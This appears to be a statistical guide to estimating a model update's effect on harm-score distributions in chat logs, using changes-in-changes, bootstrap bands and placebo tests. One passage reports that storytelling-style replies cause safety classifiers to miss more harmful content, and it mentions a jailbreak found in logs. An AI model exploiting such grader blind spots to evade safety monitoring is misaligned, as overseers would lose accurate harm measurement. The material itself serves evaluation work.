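An analyst also can't predict the direction of the change from knowing who developed the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines five version updates in essay grading. All five changed the graders' severity, and the direction and size of the change varied even within one family of models. A standard measure of agreement also clearly changed in four of the five. That measure falls when a grader becomes uniformly stricter, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of essays changed. None of these three studies involved grading harm,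 but a harm grader built on the same kind of model could change in the same ways.

The safest course is to keep the texts and score all four samples with one fixed version of the grader, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for toxicity research. The wording of the grading instructions should stay fixed too. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewordings that kept a safety policy's meaning changed 7.6% of Gemini Flash's verdicts and 3.6% of Claude Haiku's, beyond ordinary variation between runs, but had no such effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's.

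If the developer has deleted the older texts but the old version of the grader is still available, it can run both versions on a recent sample from each group. A plot of new scores against old ones will show whether the new scores rise with the old ones and whether the relationship is the same in both groups.

### Grader errors that differ between groups

A change in the grader causes bias when it affects one group more than the other. Suppose a new version doubles scores for Portuguese text and leaves English scores unchanged. If half the treated group's conversations are in Portuguese and all of the comparison group's are in English, the map will not include the change, and the update will appear to have raised harm. Matching by language solves this only if the comparison group has Portuguese conversations too.

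Matching cannot remove grading errors that the update causes by changing how the model writes. The new style appears only in the treated group's later replies, so no comparison conversation shows how it affects the grader's scores. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests the effect of style by having a language model rewrite the same replies in other styles, which barely changed human judgments. In a storytelling style, the share of harmful replies that the graders missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Bullet points slightly improved every grader's accuracy.

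Suppose a grader normally misses 10% of harmful replies, and an update makes the model write more like a storyteller without making it safer. If the miss rate rises to 34%, the flagged share falls from 6% to 4.4%. Changes-in-changes and a simple before-and-after comparison would both attribute the whole drop to the update.

Smaller changes in style usually matter less. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed passages before or after 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals, without changing the replies themselves. The nine passages barely affected the verdicts of most of the eight graders. On the vulnerable graders, passages that only changed the tone flipped up to 2.1% of verdicts. This error would be small on a benchmark where half the replies are harmful, but in live traffic with a harm rate of 2%, the same error rate among harmless replies would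 roughly double the flagged share.

Gutknecht and Liu provide bounds for outcomes that include false zeros, such as drug use that survey respondents conceal. Let α be the largest share of harmful replies that the grader could be wrongly scoring as zero. If the grader flags a share r of all replies, the true rate lies between r and r/(1 − α). In the yes-or-no example with α at 20%, the treated group's counterfactual rate is between 0 and 7.5%, and its actual rate after the update is between 2% and 2.5%. The effect is between −5.5 and +2.5 percentage points, compared with −4 and +2 for a perfect grader. With no limit on α, the bounds on the counterfactual become uninformative.

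A second, more careful grader can reveal some of the missed harm. If it flags 6% of a random half of the conversations and the usual grader flags 4.5% of the other half, then at least an eighth of all harmful conversations across both halves went unflagged, assuming that neither grader raises false alarms. Gutknecht and Liu use respondents' cooperativeness in a similar way to study whether legalising marijuana changed its use among 13- and 14-year-olds in the US, over 90% of whom reported no use. Ignoring underreporting, they found little evidence of an effect except at the extreme top of the distribution. Once they allowed for it, they could rule out a decrease at the very top and an increase somewhat lower down.

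Real graders do raise false alarms, and these matter most when harm is rare. If a grader wrongly flags a share a of harmless conversations and misses a share m of harmful ones, the true harm rate is

(r − a) / (1 − a − m).

If the false-alarm rate a is 1% and the miss rate m is 20% in all four samples, the true rates in the example fall from 6.3% to 1.3% in the treated group and from 3.8% to 1.3% in the comparison group. Under the independence assumption, the estimated effect is then −0.8 percentage points, close to the original estimate of −1. But if the new model's style lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.5% only in the treated group's later sample, the estimate shrinks to −0.2 points.

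Reviewers therefore need to label a random sample of conversations from each group and period, rather than check the grader once on a benchmark. Estimating a 1% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmless conversations per sample. Finding enough harmful conversations to estimate the miss rate requires labeling many more, unless reviewers oversample conversations with high scores and correct for this in the estimate.

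## Estimating effects and their uncertainty for each user group

Once a fixed grader has scored all four samples, an analyst can estimate the update's effects with a few lines of code. Estimating how much of the result could be due to chance takes longer, especially when a developer wants separate results for teenagers, new accounts or Portuguese speakers.

### From four samples to a table of effects

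1. Choose the user groups to report on before looking at any results. Within each one, divide the conversations into subgroups by topic or another feature, and sort each subgroup's scores into the four samples.
2. For each of the treated group's earlier conversations, find the share of earlier comparison scores at or below its score.
3. In the later comparison sample, find the lowest score with at least that share of scores at or below it. This is the conversation's predicted score without the update.
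4. Count the treated conversations that scored outside the earlier comparison range, and leave out the quantiles that depend on them.
5. Combine the predicted scores from all the subgroups in a user group, weighting each subgroup by its share of the treated group's later conversations.
6. For each user group, subtract the quantiles of the predicted scores from those of the observed later scores, at ranks such as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. Do the same for the share of scores above a danger threshold.
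7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 on resampled data to get a confidence band for each user group.

For example, suppose a treated conversation scored 12 before the update, and the earlier comparison scores in its subgroup were 3, 8, 11, 20 and 35. Three of the five are at or below 12. If the later comparison scores are 4, 10, 18, 33 and 50, the predicted score is 18, the lowest later score with at least three fifths of the later scores at or below it.

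An analyst who also wants one result for all users must choose how to combine the groups. *Distributional Difference-in-Differences* (Hounyo, 2026) compares two ways. Averaging the groups' quantile effects gives the average effect at a given rank within a group, while pooling the groups' distributions before finding the quantiles gives the effect at that rank among all conversations. The two results can have opposite signs. In data on minimum wages and county employment, Hounyo changed only the order of combining groups and finding quantiles, and the estimated effect at the 10th percentile went from −0.050 to +0.068.

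Pooling the user groups seems the better default for a safety update, because the worst 1% of all conversations may come mostly from one group. Averaging across groups isn't a problem for the share of conversations above a threshold, because the weighted average of the groups' changes in that share equals the overall change.

### Where the error comes from

All four samples contribute sampling error to a quantile effect. Let q be the rank of interest, and let p be the rank in the earlier comparison sample of the treated group's earlier score at q. Write n₀₀, n₀₁ and n₁₀ for the sizes of the earlier comparison, later comparison and earlier treated samples. If the samples are independent, Athey and Imbens show that the variance of the estimated counterfactual score in large samples is

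p(1 − p)/f₀₁² × (1/n₀₀ + 1/n₀₁) + [f₀₀/(f₀₁f₁₀)]² × q(1 − q)/n₁₀.

Each f is a density, which measures how tightly scores cluster near a given value. The densities f₀₀ and f₁₀ are evaluated at the treated group's earlier score, and f₀₁ is evaluated at the counterfactual score. The variance of the effect also includes the ordinary sampling variance of the treated group's observed later quantile.

In the main example, the treated group's scores went from 0–20 to 0–24 and the comparison group's from 0–40 to 0–60. The effect at the 90th percentile was −5.4. With 1,000 conversations in each sample, the variance is made up as follows:

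| Sample | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|
| Comparison group before | 0.89 |
| Comparison group after | 0.89 |
| Treated group before | 0.08 |
| Treated group after | 0.05 |

The standard error is the square root of the total, about 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −8.1 to −2.7. The comparison group accounts for 93% of the variance. Quadrupling the number of comparison conversations in both periods would cut the standard error to 0.76 points, while quadrupling the number of treated ones would barely change it.

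The density f₀₁ matters most because it appears in the denominator of every term in the formula. If later comparison scores were half as dense near the counterfactual score of 27, that score's standard error would double. Harm scores are usually sparse at the top of the scale, where developers most want precise estimates.

Standard errors can grow quickly toward the upper tail of a distribution. In their *Supplement to "Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences Models"*, Athey and Imbens (2006) re-examined an increase in disability benefits for high earners in Kentucky, with low earners as the comparison group and between 1,161 and 1,703 workers in each sample. The estimated effect on time away from work was 1 week at the median (standard error 0.51) and 5 weeks at the 90th percentile (standard error 2.55).

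### How few conversations are in the tail

Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 score above the 99.9th percentile. If the analyst splits them into ten equal user groups, each group has 10 conversations above its own 99.9th percentile. A 95% confidence interval for that percentile runs from about the group's 17th-highest score to its 4th-highest, and the first could easily be a mildly worrying reply and the second a dangerous one. If the 100,000 conversations are divided equally among all four samples, each group has only two or three such conversations per sample.

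A developer with this much data could report the 99.9th percentile for all users together and the 99th for each group. With 10,000 conversations per group in each sample, 100 would lie above the 99th percentile. This assumes that the groups are the same size and that each conversation comes from a different user.

### Resampling users

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by re-estimating the effects on resampled data. For each round, a program draws conversations at random from the original samples, allowing repeats, until it has new samples of the same size. The spread of the estimates across 1,000 rounds shows how much they vary by chance. Athey and Imbens draw separately within each of the four samples.

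For chat logs, the bootstrap should draw users instead of conversations, and keep all of each drawn user's conversations from both periods. Conversations from one person tend to resemble each other, so a hundred from one user provide less information than one each from a hundred users. If every user has m conversations and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent conversations. With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 2.2 times as large. The problem is probably worse among severe conversations. For example, a bootstrap by conversation would treat every use of WildChat's Narotica jailbreak as independent, although they all came from a small number of IP addresses.

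The bootstrap cannot correct the error from using the wrong formula. In simulations by Athey and Imbens with 100 scores per sample, 95% bootstrap intervals for the average effect contained the true value 94.6% of the time when scores were continuous. When they rounded the scores but kept the continuous formula, coverage fell to 85.6% with ten levels and 4.6% with two. Their discrete formula with the independence assumption raised coverage to 94.3% with ten levels, but only to 53.1% with two.

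The bootstrap is also unreliable at the very top of the distribution, because it can only redraw scores already in the sample. For this case, Sasaki and Wang's *ECIC* provides a Stata command that estimates changes-in-changes effects at extreme quantiles from repeated cross-sections.

### Bands for all quantiles at once

If a table reports 19 quantile effects with a separate 95% interval for each, the chance of at least one false finding can exceed 5%. A claim such as "the update reduced harm throughout the top half of the distribution" therefore needs a uniform band, which has a 95% chance of containing the true effects at all the listed ranks together.

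The analyst can compute the critical value from the existing bootstrap draws, using a standard recipe in *Nonparametric Identification in Panels using Quantiles* (2013). In each draw, the program takes the distance between the new and original estimates at every rank, divides it by the standard error at that rank, and keeps the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maxima then replaces the usual 1.96 in the confidence intervals.

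In the diff-diff tutorial on customer spending, the uniform band's critical value is 3.26, so the band is about two thirds wider than the separate intervals. At the 55th percentile, the separate interval runs from $0.08 to $5.76 and seems to show an effect, but the uniform band includes zero. The band excludes zero at every listed rank from the 5th to the 50th percentile, which supports the claim that the loyalty programme raised spending in the lower half of the distribution. Above the median, the data are compatible with both no effect and fairly large effects. The standard error is $3.37 at the 95th percentile, compared with $0.83 at the 5th.

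This recipe assumes continuous scores. For scores with only a few levels, *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes* (2016) builds bands around the distribution functions, then converts them into bands for the quantiles and their differences. An analyst could apply this method to changes-in-changes wherever the discrete model gives a single counterfactual distribution. However, according to *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* (2026), bands of this kind can be too wide and may even be unbounded near the ends of the distribution.

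### Testing many user groups

If an update has no effect and a developer checks ten independent user groups, there is a 40% chance that at least one 95% band will exclude zero. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of groups, so each group gets a 99.5% band. With 1,000 bootstrap draws, only five maxima lie beyond the 99.5% point, so 10,000 draws would be safer.

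The analyst can often get narrower bands by taking the largest standardized error across all groups and ranks in each draw. This accounts for correlation between the groups' errors, which arises, for instance, when groups share comparison conversations.

To claim that the update helped one group more than another, the analyst has to test the difference between the two effects. Suppose the effect is −4 points for teenagers and −2 for adults, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the teenagers' effect is distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the effects is 2 points, with a standard error of about 2.1 if the estimates are independent, so these results are poor evidence that the groups responded differently.

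### Shocks that affect a whole group

All these calculations treat users as independent, but a local news event can affect thousands of conversations at once. Resampling users cannot measure the uncertainty this creates, because the same event affects every resampled treated group.

Athey and Imbens develop their method for many individuals in two groups and two periods, and do not deal with shocks specific to each group. They cite Donald and Lang, who argued in 2001 that conventional standard errors can be too small when there are these shocks and few groups.

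Suppose the main example had a million independent conversations in each sample. The average effect of −3 points would have a margin of error of about 0.06. But suppose local events also typically move each group's average by about 1 point between periods, independently of the other group. The difference between the two groups' changes would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the margin of error would be about 2.8 however many conversations the developer collected. Splitting the treated country into ten user groups wouldn't help, because they would all experience the same events. The developer needs more treated and comparison countries, or more periods in which to see how much the groups normally diverge.

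### Comparing user groups fairly

An update can lower scores equally in two groups and still prevent much more danger in one of them. Suppose that a score of 60 or more indicates a dangerous conversation, and that the update lowers all high scores by 5 points:

| | Teenagers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per month | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Effect at the 99th percentile | −5 points | −5 points |
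| Dangerous share without the update | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Share that would have scored from 60 to just under 65 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Dangerous share with the update | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Dangerous conversations prevented per month | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Dangerous conversations remaining per month | 500 | 15,000 |

The share of conversations that were dangerous fell by three quarters among teenagers and by one quarter among adults, because most of the teenagers' dangerous conversations had been just above the threshold.

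The quantile effect can be used to check whether scores fell by the same amount in both groups. To see how much safer the average conversation became, the developer should compare the changes in the share of dangerous conversations, which fell more among teenagers. The update prevented more dangerous conversations among adults only because they use the service more, and adults also have most of the dangerous conversations that remain. I expect a safety team to care most about the shares and the remaining counts, but these depend heavily on the threshold, so the team should repeat the comparison with at least one other threshold.

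The same quantile effect can also have different consequences for groups that start from different distributions. If the 99th percentile is 62 for one group and 85 for the other, a 5-point drop brings the first group's 99th percentile below the threshold but leaves the second group's far above it.

### Testing whether the effect varies across the distribution

Two papers from 2026 present tests of different hypotheses about treatment heterogeneity. The test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues uses the changes-in-changes map to convert the treated group's earlier scores into predicted scores, then compares these with the observed scores using the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure adds the average similarity between pairs of observed scores to that between pairs of predicted scores, then subtracts twice the average similarity between observed and predicted scores. With a suitable definition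 of similarity, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The test's null hypothesis is therefore that the update had no effect on the distribution. An update that lowered every score by 5 points would violate this hypothesis, even though its effect is the same at every rank. The test also needs panel data.

In simulations with 50 to 1,000 treated units, the test gave false alarms 3% to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%, and detected real differences at least 75% of the time. The simulations treated the estimated map as exactly right when generating the later scores, so they provide little evidence about how well the test handles errors in the map.

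Bhattacharjee and colleagues also applied the test to a well-known study of 331 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, and 79 in Pennsylvania, which did not. They rejected the hypothesis of no effect on the distribution of employment (p = 0.00017). The p-value is based on the number of restaurants, but the study compared only two states, so a shock to either one could also explain the result.

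In *Tuning-Free Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity via Expectile Processes*, Lu and Song (2026) test whether the treatment shifts the whole distribution by the same amount. They use expectiles, which generalize the mean as quantiles generalize the median. If the shift is constant, the gap between the treated and untreated expectiles equals the average effect at every level. The test statistic is either the largest departure from that average or the total squared departure. They find the critical value by randomly reweighting each observation's contribution many times, which doesn't require estimating densities or choosing settings.

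Lu and Song designed the test for randomized experiments, so a developer with a randomly held-back group could use it directly, but it does not account for the extra error in a changes-in-changes counterfactual. An analyst can instead reuse the existing bootstrap draws. *Robust Uniform Inference for Quantile Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2017) does this in another setting, using one set of draws to test both for no effect and for a constant effect. To test for a constant effect, the analyst could use the largest gap between any quantile effect and the average of all the quantile effects as the statistic. The critical value comes from how much those gaps vary around their original estimates across the draws.

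Rejecting the hypothesis of a constant effect may be less informative than it seems. If most conversations score zero, no update can lower every score by the same amount, so any update that reduces harm has a varying effect. Whether the effect varies also depends on the scale. In the main example, the update lowered every quantile by 20%, so its effect varies in points but is constant in logarithms.

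### Available software

The R package qte is the most complete for groups that receive an update at different times. According to Callaway's manual for version 2.0.0, its cic function handles panel data and repeated cross-sections, accepts covariates, and produces uniform bands by default. It pools distributions across groups before finding the quantiles. Its defaults stop at the 95th percentile and use only 100 bootstrap draws, which does not suit safety work. Another R package, Kluser's ecic, estimates effects for every pair of groups and periods and combines them, with bootstrap standard errors and plots over time. It is unrelated to Sasaki and Wang's Stata command of the same name.

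Stata has two commands called cic. Kranker's *CIC* includes the continuous and discrete models, with and without the independence assumption, so it is the natural choice for flags and short scales. The one Melly describes in *Stata* is for analyses with covariates.

*Changes-in-Changes (CiC) and Quantile DiD*, from the Python package diff-diff, documents an estimator for two groups and two periods, with uniform bands fixed at the 95% level. The estimator does not provide bounds for discrete scores or standard errors from a formula, and it does not support staggered releases.

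Neither the qte package nor diff-diff documents an option for resampling by user when users have several conversations each. According to qte's manual, its "cl" setting controls parallel computing, not clustering by user. With repeated cross-sections, diff-diff resamples rows, which in chat logs are individual conversations. Its panel mode keeps each unit's two periods together, so an analyst could give every account one score per period, such as its worst, but the results would then describe accounts rather than conversations. To resample users while keeping the conversation as the unit of analysis, the analyst has to write the resampling loop and use the package only for the point estimates.

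## Testing the assumptions with earlier periods and rival models

Continuous scores from one period before an update and one period after it cannot test the central assumptions of changes-in-changes. Whatever the three untreated distributions look like, an analyst can write down a version of Athey and Imbens's model that fits them exactly:

1. Define each conversation's latent risk as the score it would get under the conditions before the update date. Each group's earlier distribution is then simply its mix of latent risk.
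2. For the later period, let the quantile-quantile map turn risk into a score. The map preserves order, and by construction it turns the comparison group's earlier distribution into its later one.

The treated group's scores after the update are the only ones not used to estimate the counterfactual, and they can't test the method's assumptions because those assumptions don't cover scores with the update. The data can show whether the treated group's earlier scores lie within the comparison group's range, but not whether each group's mix of risk stayed stable or whether the same mapping from earlier to later scores would have applied to both groups without the update.

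Earlier periods make some of this testable, because neither group had received the update yet.

### Pretending that the update came earlier

A placebo test applies the method to a date when no update was released. Suppose a developer released an update on 1 August and has scores from June and July. The analyst pretends the update came on 1 July, predicts the treated group's July distribution from the other three samples, and compares the prediction with the observed July scores at every quantile. A gap larger than sampling error means the assumptions failed between June and July.

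For example, suppose the comparison group's scores spread evenly from 0 to 40 in June and from 0 to 50 in July, so the map multiplies each score by 1.25. The treated group's June scores spread evenly from 0 to 20, so its predicted July scores spread evenly from 0 to 25. Of its actual July scores, 98% spread evenly from 0 to 24.5, and the other 2% from 24.5 to 44.5.

| | Predicted for July | Observed in July | Gap |
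|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5 | 12.7 | +0.2 |
| Median | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 24.75 | 34.5 | +9.75 |

This comparison group is a poor choice for studying the worst conversations, because something raised the highest scores in the treated group alone. If that influence disappeared in August, the method could wrongly attribute a fall of several points at the 99th percentile to the update. An analyst who tested only the mean would probably have accepted the group.

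Schindl and colleagues propose assumptions between requiring only the mean to be right and requiring every quantile to be right. They describe a distribution by its L-moments. The first L-moment is the mean, the second is half the expected gap between two randomly chosen scores, and the third measures asymmetry. In their version of changes-in-changes, an analyst can, for example, estimate the update's effect on the spread of scores by assuming only that the predicted distribution has the right second L-moment. The approach seems better suited to broad changes in shape than to rare harms. In the example, the first and second L-moments are each off by only about 0.2 points, although the 99th percentile is off by almost 10.

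*Probability-Feasible Historical Transport* (Hounyo, 2026) lists a stable transformation across earlier periods as the only testable implication of changes-in-changes. In Athey and Imbens's model, however, the transformation may change freely from month to month, so scores could rise by 25% in July and 50% in August. The test is whether both groups underwent the same transformation within each pair of months.

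The WildChat logs would allow such a test because they begin 11 weeks before OpenAI's June 2023 update. An analyst could pretend the update came in mid-May and check whether scores from the GPT-4 service predict those from the GPT-3.5 service.

### What a passed placebo test leaves open

A test can pass because the samples are too small. With 1,000 conversations in each sample, the standard error of the gap at the 99th percentile in the example is about 3.3 points. A 95% interval for that percentile alone would exclude zero, but a uniform band using the critical value of 3.26 from the diff-diff tutorial would not. With 10,000 conversations in each sample, both would exclude zero. The analyst should report how large a gap the test could have missed.

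A deeper problem is that two groups may move together until July and then separate in August because of an election, a new jailbreak or a competitor's launch. Hounyo points out that earlier outcomes can refute a model but cannot show which bias will occur after the policy. The length of the test also matters. If the study compares the three months before the update with the three months after, a two-week placebo test gives little evidence of how much the groups might drift apart.

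An analyst with a year of monthly scores can repeat the test for 11 pairs of neighbouring months. The spread of the resulting gaps shows how much the groups normally diverge, including the effects of local events, which a bootstrap that resamples users can't measure. If the gaps at the 99th percentile often reach 5 points in either direction, an estimated effect of −4 is within the normal range, even if its bootstrap interval is narrow.

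If an analyst tries several comparison groups and keeps the one that passes, that group is more likely to have passed by chance. This selection also makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable, as with Sant'Anna and Xu's test for compositional change. It is better to choose the comparison group and the placebo dates before looking at the results.

### Outcomes the update could not have changed

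A placebo outcome is one that the update should not have affected. The analyst applies changes-in-changes to it at the real update date, so this check, unlike a test on earlier months, covers the same period as the main estimate.

The harm score of a user's first prompt after the update is a natural placebo outcome, since the new model has not yet replied. Suppose these scores are evenly spread in both groups, and their range stays at 0–40 in the comparison group but widens from 0–20 to 0–23 in the treated group. The estimated effect is then a rise of 1.5 points at the median and 2.7 at the 90th percentile. The treated group's requests probably became riskier for reasons unrelated to the update, though publicity about it could also have influenced what people asked. The analyst can't simply subtract these figures from the estimated effect on replies, because a prompt that scores 2 points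 higher doesn't necessarily lead to a reply that scores 2 points higher.

Part of the score's range can sometimes serve as the placebo. In Hounyo's example, a minimum wage of about $9 should not change the share of people employed at $18 an hour. Similarly, a filter that replaces every reply scoring 60 or more with a refusal scoring zero should not change the share of replies scoring between 20 and 40. If the method predicts 10% in that band and the analyst observes 14%, either the groups changed differently for reasons unrelated to the filter or the filter had side effects. For example, users who met a refusal may have rephrased their requests and received milder replies. Scoring only the first reply in each conversation would reduce this problem. Hounyo similarly warns that a higher minimum wage can raise the pay of people who already earned more.

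Tests on prompts or on the middle of the scale do not detect every error. For instance, they would not show whether the new model's writing style causes the grader to miss more of the most harmful replies.

### Bounds from several earlier periods

Hounyo also uses earlier periods to replace the assumptions of changes-in-changes with one called historical transport. This assumption is that, without the intervention, the gap between the two groups' distributions would have been a weighted average of the gaps in earlier periods. The weights must be the same for every part of the distribution, but they are unknown, so the result is a range of possible effects.

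Suppose a grader uses three levels of harm, and that the gaps below are in percentage points:

| | No harm | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated share minus comparison share, May | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Treated share minus comparison share, June | +1 | −5 | +4 |
| Comparison group after the update date | 94% | 3% | 3% |

Adding the May gaps to the comparison group's later shares gives a counterfactual severe share of 5%, and adding the June gaps gives 7%. But the June gaps would also make the share of mild conversations −2%. Averaging the two months' gaps keeps that share from being negative only if June's weight is at most one half, so the counterfactual severe share must lie between 5% and 6%. If the observed severe share is 4%, the update lowered it by 1 to 2 percentage points. Hounyo proves that bounds of this kind are the narrowest that the assumption allows.

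If every choice of weights gives a negative share somewhere, the data contradict the assumption, but the analyst has to allow for sampling error. In one set of Hounyo's simulations, rejecting the model whenever the estimated shares were impossible meant rejecting a correct model about half the time. A test that accounted for each share's standard error did so less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 treated units, this test had a 69% chance of detecting a contradiction of 2% of the distribution.

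Historical transport allows the order of conversations to change, as it might if requests about extremism become riskier before elections and requests about dieting become riskier in January. However, it requires the month of the update to resemble some mix of earlier months. Changes-in-changes can handle conditions unlike any in the past, such as a jailbreak that raises scores to new highs, as long as both groups follow the same order-preserving map.

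Hounyo compares the two methods on the 1993 expansion of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax benefit that is largest for working parents. Single mothers are the treated group, and single women without children are the comparison group. A placebo test used the gaps from 1991 and 1992 to predict mothers' earnings in 1993, before the larger credit took effect. At every earnings level, the predicted share of mothers earning up to that amount was within 3.2 percentage points of the observed share (p = 0.96).

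For 1996, the estimated gain in mothers' employment is 11.5 to 13.9 points using transport and 15 to 16 using changes-in-changes. By then, childless women's earnings had moved outside their historical range, which makes the transport estimate for that year doubtful. Many states had also obtained waivers from federal welfare rules, which may have pushed mothers into work. When Hounyo dropped the 27 states with waivers approved by 1995, the transport estimate fell to between 8.4 and 11.8 points. The placebo test for 1993 was successful, but it did not reveal these later changes.

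A developer that releases an update in several countries should run such checks in each one. In Hounyo's data on five US states that raised their minimum wages, the average counterfactual was a valid distribution even though no single state's was, because positive shares in one state offset negative shares in another.

### Comparison groups that work under several assumptions

Callaway and colleagues look for comparison groups so similar to the treated group that the choice of method matters much less. When several hidden traits affect the scores, matching the groups' score distributions just before the update is not enough, but matching them over more earlier periods can be. If distressed users and jailbreakers react differently to events, two groups with different mixes of them are unlikely to have matching scores month after month.

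The table shows when matching a comparison group to the treated group is enough to estimate the average effect from later scores alone:

| What the groups have in common before the update | Difference-in-differences | Changes-in-changes | Several hidden traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean in one period | Yes | No | No |
| The means in several periods | Yes | No | Only if the traits' effects add up in a simple linear way |
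| The joint distribution over several periods | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The results that allow for several traits require enough earlier periods, and they require that every trait affecting scores after the update also affected them before it. The second requirement would fail if a new jailbreak made scores depend on a skill that previously had no effect.

If several untreated groups matched the treated one before the update, the analyst can also compare them with each other afterward. Suppose three untreated countries had the same distribution as the treated country in July, and their mean scores in August are 5.0, 5.1 and 7.4. With large samples, the 7.4 is evidence that the untreated countries diverged, so the treated country might have diverged too, even without the update. Equal means would be reassuring, but they would not rule out an event that affected only the treated country.

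The analyst can also subtract any small difference in means that remained before the update. The estimate is then correct even if the match is poor, as long as no group's average would have changed over time without the update.

The main drawback of this approach is that close comparison groups may not exist. Callaway and colleagues prove their results for average effects with panel data and continuous outcomes, so the results are less useful for studying the 99th percentile of anonymous chat logs. Looking for close comparison groups still seems worthwhile for a developer with records from dozens of countries.

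### Other ways to build the counterfactual

Other methods estimate the same missing distribution from different assumptions. Comparing their results shows how much an estimate depends on the assumptions of changes-in-changes.

**Distribution regression.** Fernández-Val, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Regression Difference-In-Differences*, apply difference-in-differences to the share of scores below each cut-off, after transforming the shares so that the answer stays between 0 and 100%. One common transformation uses the odds, p/(1 − p), of a share p. The counterfactual share C(y) then satisfies

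odds of C(y) = odds of F₁₀(y) × odds of F₀₁(y) / odds of F₀₀(y).

This method assumes that, without the update, the ratio between the two groups' odds would have stayed the same at every cut-off. Suppose the comparison group's harm rate rises from 2% to 4% and the treated group's starts at 6%. The method then gives a counterfactual rate of 11.5%, compared with 7.9% from the discrete changes-in-changes model with the independence assumption. The higher figure seems more plausible if the treated group also has more near misses.

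The result depends on the chosen transformation but not on the scale of the score. Fernández-Val and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot verify the assumption, though an analyst can examine it in earlier periods. They also extend the method to two outcomes at once, which a developer could use to study whether an update changed the relationship between harmful replies and needless refusals.

*Quantile treatment effects in difference in differences models with panel data* (Callaway and Li, 2019) uses data on the same units over three periods. It assumes that, without the treatment, changes in outcomes would have had the same distribution in both groups. It also assumes stable dependence, which means that the relationship between a unit's starting outcome and its later change stays the same over time. For example, if the highest-scoring accounts had the largest increases last month, they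 would have had the largest increases again this month without the treatment.

For an August update, the analyst takes three steps with each treated account:

1. Find the rank of its June score in the treated group, and take the treated group's July score at that rank.
2. Find the rank of its change from June to July in the treated group, and take the comparison group's change from July to August at that rank.
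3. Add the two numbers to get a predicted August score.

For example, an account might have a June score at the 90th percentile and a change at the 80th. If the treated group's 90th percentile in July was 18 and the comparison group's 80th-percentile change was +4, the predicted score is 22. The mean of these predictions always equals the mean predicted by difference-in-differences. Callaway and Li expect their method to do better than changes-in-changes when the groups' distributions differ greatly, especially in the tails, because it does not require the comparison group's scores to cover the range of the treated group's. But it uses changes in points, so its results depend on how the scores are scaled, and it is not designed for scores that are mostly zero.

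*Distributional synthetic controls* (Gunsilius, 2022) combines several comparison groups. The analyst finds the weighted average of their quantiles that best reproduces the treated group's quantiles before the update, then applies the same weights afterwards. Suppose one comparison group's scores range from 0 to 40 before the update and from 0 to 60 after it, while another's range from 0 to 10 before and from 0 to 15 after. Weights of one third and two thirds reproduce a treated range of 0 to 20 before the update and give a counterfactual range of 0 to 30 after it. If the second group's range had stayed at 0 to 10, the counterfactual range would have been 0 to 26.7.

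This method assumes that the best weights before the update would also have been the best ones after it. It works with ties and repeated cross-sections, and it needs only one earlier period, though more would show whether the weights are stable. Gunsilius also suggests treating each comparison group in turn as if it had received the intervention. If the update had an effect, the treated group should show the largest change. With 19 similar comparison groups, the treated group would show the largest change about 5% of the time even if the update had no effect.

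The table applies all these methods to the main example from earlier sections, in which the comparison group went from 0–40 to 0–60 and the treated group from 0–20 to 0–24. The Callaway and Li row assumes that accounts keep their ranks and that the largest increases go to the highest-scoring accounts. The synthetic control uses the additional group that went from 0–10 to 0–15.

| Method | Counterfactual range | Effect at the median | Effect at the 90th percentile |
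|---|---|---|---|
| Changes-in-changes | 0 to 30 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Distribution regression with odds | 0 to 20 | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| Callaway and Li | 0 to 40 | −8 | −14.4 |
| Distributional synthetic control | 0 to 30 | −3 | −5.4 |

Distribution regression gives the opposite sign at the 90th percentile because no treated conversation scored above 20 before the update. A share of zero has odds of zero, so the method predicts that none would have scored above 20 later without the update either. Real scores rarely have such a sharp cutoff, so the disagreement would usually be smaller.

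### When the methods agree and disagree

If the methods disagree, the result depends on an assumption about how the groups would have changed without the update, but the disagreement does not show which assumption is right. A placebo test of each method can help narrow the choice. The analyst can also look for the part of the distribution that causes the disagreement, as a published application illustrates.

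In their study of disability benefits in Kentucky, Athey and Imbens compare several estimates of the effect on weeks away from work:

| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences in weeks | −0.77 | 0.23 | 5.23 | 0.95 |
| Difference-in-differences in logarithms | −0.02 | 0.97 | 5.87 | 1.63 |
| Discrete changes-in-changes with the independence assumption | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.39 |

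The methods roughly agree at the 90th percentile and disagree lower down. The comparison group's mean rose by 0.77 weeks because of the longest absences, while its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles did not change. Difference-in-differences in weeks added 0.77 to every worker's predicted absence, which made it look as if higher benefits had shortened the briefest ones. That is a good reason to prefer changes-in-changes at the 25th percentile. None of the three estimates of the mean is distinguishable from zero.

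Callaway and Li found more agreement between methods when they studied the effect of higher minimum wages on county unemployment. The average effect was close to zero, but unemployment fell at the 10th percentile and rose at the median and above. Changes-in-changes and quantile difference-in-differences gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one method's assumptions.

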